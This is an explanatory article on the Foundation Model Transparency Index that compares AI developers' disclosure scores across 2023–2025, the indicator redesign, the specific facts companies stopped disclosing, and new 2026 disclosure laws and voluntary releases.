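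The other explanation is that companies that don't write reports are less transparent in general. To test this, the team looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as released weights, terms of use or a change log. A researcher should be able to find these about as easily as the company can. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. The others therefore scored about a quarter lower on these indicators, but more than half lower overall. Both explanations seem to be right, and the first probably matters more, though six indicators and 13 companies are too few to be sure.

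The team also used an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, to search for the same information about the six companies. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, and it missed material they had found on an average of 8. It also returned irrelevant material that experts had to remove. Overlooked material doesn't always mean a lost point, so these numbers don't measure how much too low the 2023 scores were, but they support the team's original worry that a manual search misses a lot.

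### A new set of indicators

The averages of 58 and 41 are on different scales. Only 9 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition were carried over unchanged. The team derived another 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 new ones on topics such as synthetic data, government contracts and whistleblower protection.

The team based several of the changes on what it had learned from earlier disclosures, including that some thresholds were too generous. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimized for after the initial training. To earn a point for a reproducible evaluation, it has to publish the code and prompts.

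Other changes made points easier to earn. The team now asks for the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of a full list. This is more realistic for a company with thousands of sources, although a legally sensitive source may be too small to be included.

A company can also earn a point by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming who does, such as a cloud provider. The team also generally awards the point when a company clearly explains that a contract forbids disclosure. Under that rule, AI21 Labs might have received the labor protections point, which it missed in 2024 because of its vendor contracts. The rule is fairer to developers, but a point no longer always means that the public has learned the information.

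It is therefore unclear how much the redesign raised or lowered the average company's score. The team could find out by also scoring a few of the 2025 companies on the old indicators.

The new indicators seem clearer. Two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 pairs, up from 85.3% in 2024. The split between ones and zeros was about equally uneven in both years, so chance agreement does not explain the improvement. More exact wording probably helped, as did the sample answers, which made companies' reports more uniform.

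### The same companies over time

Comparing the same companies in each edition removes the effect of the changed line-up, though not the effect of the new indicators:

| Fixed panel | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine companies in the 2024 and 2025 editions | – | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The seven of these that wrote their own reports both times | – | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Six companies in all three editions | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
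| The same six without AI21 Labs and Amazon | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

The nine companies' average fell by 6.1 points, and the median change was −6. The rest of the 17-point fall came from replacing five developers, including the team behind StarCoder, that had averaged 62.6 in 2024 with four newcomers that averaged 21.5. None of the newcomers wrote its own report, so the reporting method accounts for part of the fall that seems to come from the change in companies.

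The 6-point fall is an average of very different changes. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven developers lost almost 15 on average. Among those seven, Mistral lost 37 and Meta 29.

Mistral's score may have fallen partly because its 2025 flagship model, unlike its 2024 one, did not have open weights, and because the company did not write its own report in 2025. It earned no upstream points that year, 15 fewer than in 2024. Meta's fall is harder to excuse, since it wrote its own report in both years and both of its models had open weights. Stanford HAI attributes part of Meta's fall to its failure to publish a technical report for Llama 4.

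By 2025, the six companies included in all three editions had together lost about 60% of the points they gained between 2023 and 2024. AI21 Labs and Amazon kept most of their gains, finishing 41 and 27 points above their 2023 scores. The other four finished an average of about 6 points below theirs. Anthropic was up 10 points and Google up 1, but OpenAI was down 13 and Meta down 23. OpenAI and Meta went from the two highest scores among the six in 2023 to the two lowest in 2025.

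OpenAI and Meta fell below their 2023 scores even though they could now write their own reports, which should have raised their scores. Either the new indicators were considerably harder for them or the companies had become more secretive.

### What companies stopped disclosing

Individual answers provide better evidence of secrecy than the totals. If a company gave a fact about its flagship model in 2024 and withheld the same fact about its next one, the public lost something regardless of how the team scores it. Wan and colleagues found several such cases:

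| Company | Fact | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| AI21 Labs | Training compute | 6.00 × 10^23 operations | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, but no number of chips |

Some of these losses are more serious than others. AI21 Labs, the great success of the 2024 edition, withheld some of the facts that had made its report valuable. It also stopped giving figures for energy and carbon emissions, and replaced an exact count of its chips with "about 1,500 processors". The public lost little when OpenAI stopped naming its provider, because its partnership with Microsoft was well known. Meta's new answer is arguably more useful than its old one, because chip-hours make it easier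 to estimate the total computation.

OpenAI and Meta held back more important information elsewhere. For GPT-4, OpenAI had described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse and how it warned, suspended or banned users. It published much less about enforcement for o3. Meta had listed the kinds of behavior it tried to prevent in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

Companies also became more explicit about refusing to answer. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged that it had no public disclosure on 30 indicators, and it gave more specific reasons for some of them:

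- Details of training data could help attackers poison the data.
- Details of compute and architecture could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer the model.
- The industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact.
- The total cost of a model is highly confidential business information.
- Some facts about distribution and effects on society are hard to measure.

On compute, Google mainly argued that the number of operations, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could help outsiders work out its approach. That is plausible, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the number of operations alone. The lack of a standard for environmental figures is a reason to agree on one, and until then Google could publish an estimate and explain its method.

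Security concerns don't always prevent disclosure. In the 2025 edition, eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models' weights from theft. Although average scores fell that year, Wan and colleagues report that the index prompted companies to disclose some of this information for the first time.

### New laws and disclosures in 2026

The team does not appear to have released another edition by early December 2026. Governments have begun to require some of the disclosures that were previously voluntary.

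The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train each new model. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the official template covers public and non-public datasets, data collected from websites, user data and synthetic data. Developers must also describe how they respect restrictions on text and data mining and how they remove illegal content. The index team aligned its 2025 indicators with this template and expected the requirement to raise scores in the next edition. That edition would be a good test of whether the summaries are informative to the public.

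*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation criteria based on the AI Act. On average, the models earned 64% of the available points. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the Act in mind, scored highest. Google and OpenAI also had models in the top ten, but these were their open-weight Gemma and GPT-OSS models, not the flagships that the index scores. Good documentation of a company's open models may therefore be weak evidence of how open the company is about its flagship.

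Releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about data either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

The EU could not penalize developers under these rules until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). But companies send their answers to the regulator,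 so the requests don't automatically make anything public.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks. Stanford HAI says the law requires transparency about the risks of the most advanced models. The index also covers other topics, such as data labor and energy use, which companies could still keep secret under such a law.

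Some companies have also begun to volunteer information about how fast their models are improving. In November 2026, OpenAI published the history of its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's figures on December 4. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such data are rarely shared. They are useful for tracking progress, but none of the 2025 indicators covers them.

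Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He accepted that publishing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the subject important enough to justify it. Even this rough figure is useful to lawmakers, because it means a law covering only models above 10^26 operations may miss some very capable ones. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

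The disclosure would probably not have earned Anthropic a point, because the index asks for the compute behind one flagship model. McCandlish gave an upper limit for most of the company's models without naming them. On LessWrong, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more compute than that limit.

Other leading companies are no more precise. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, compiled a timeline of leading models and found that developers had not reported training compute for any of them. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and almost all the leading models of the past year have no estimate.

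Anthropic may score higher on another compute indicator, which covers how a company divides its computing power internally. It earned no compute points in 2025, but it has since published a snapshot of this allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Companies are also showing some outsiders information that they don't release to the public. Anthropic gave METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers advance faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's account of that evidence.
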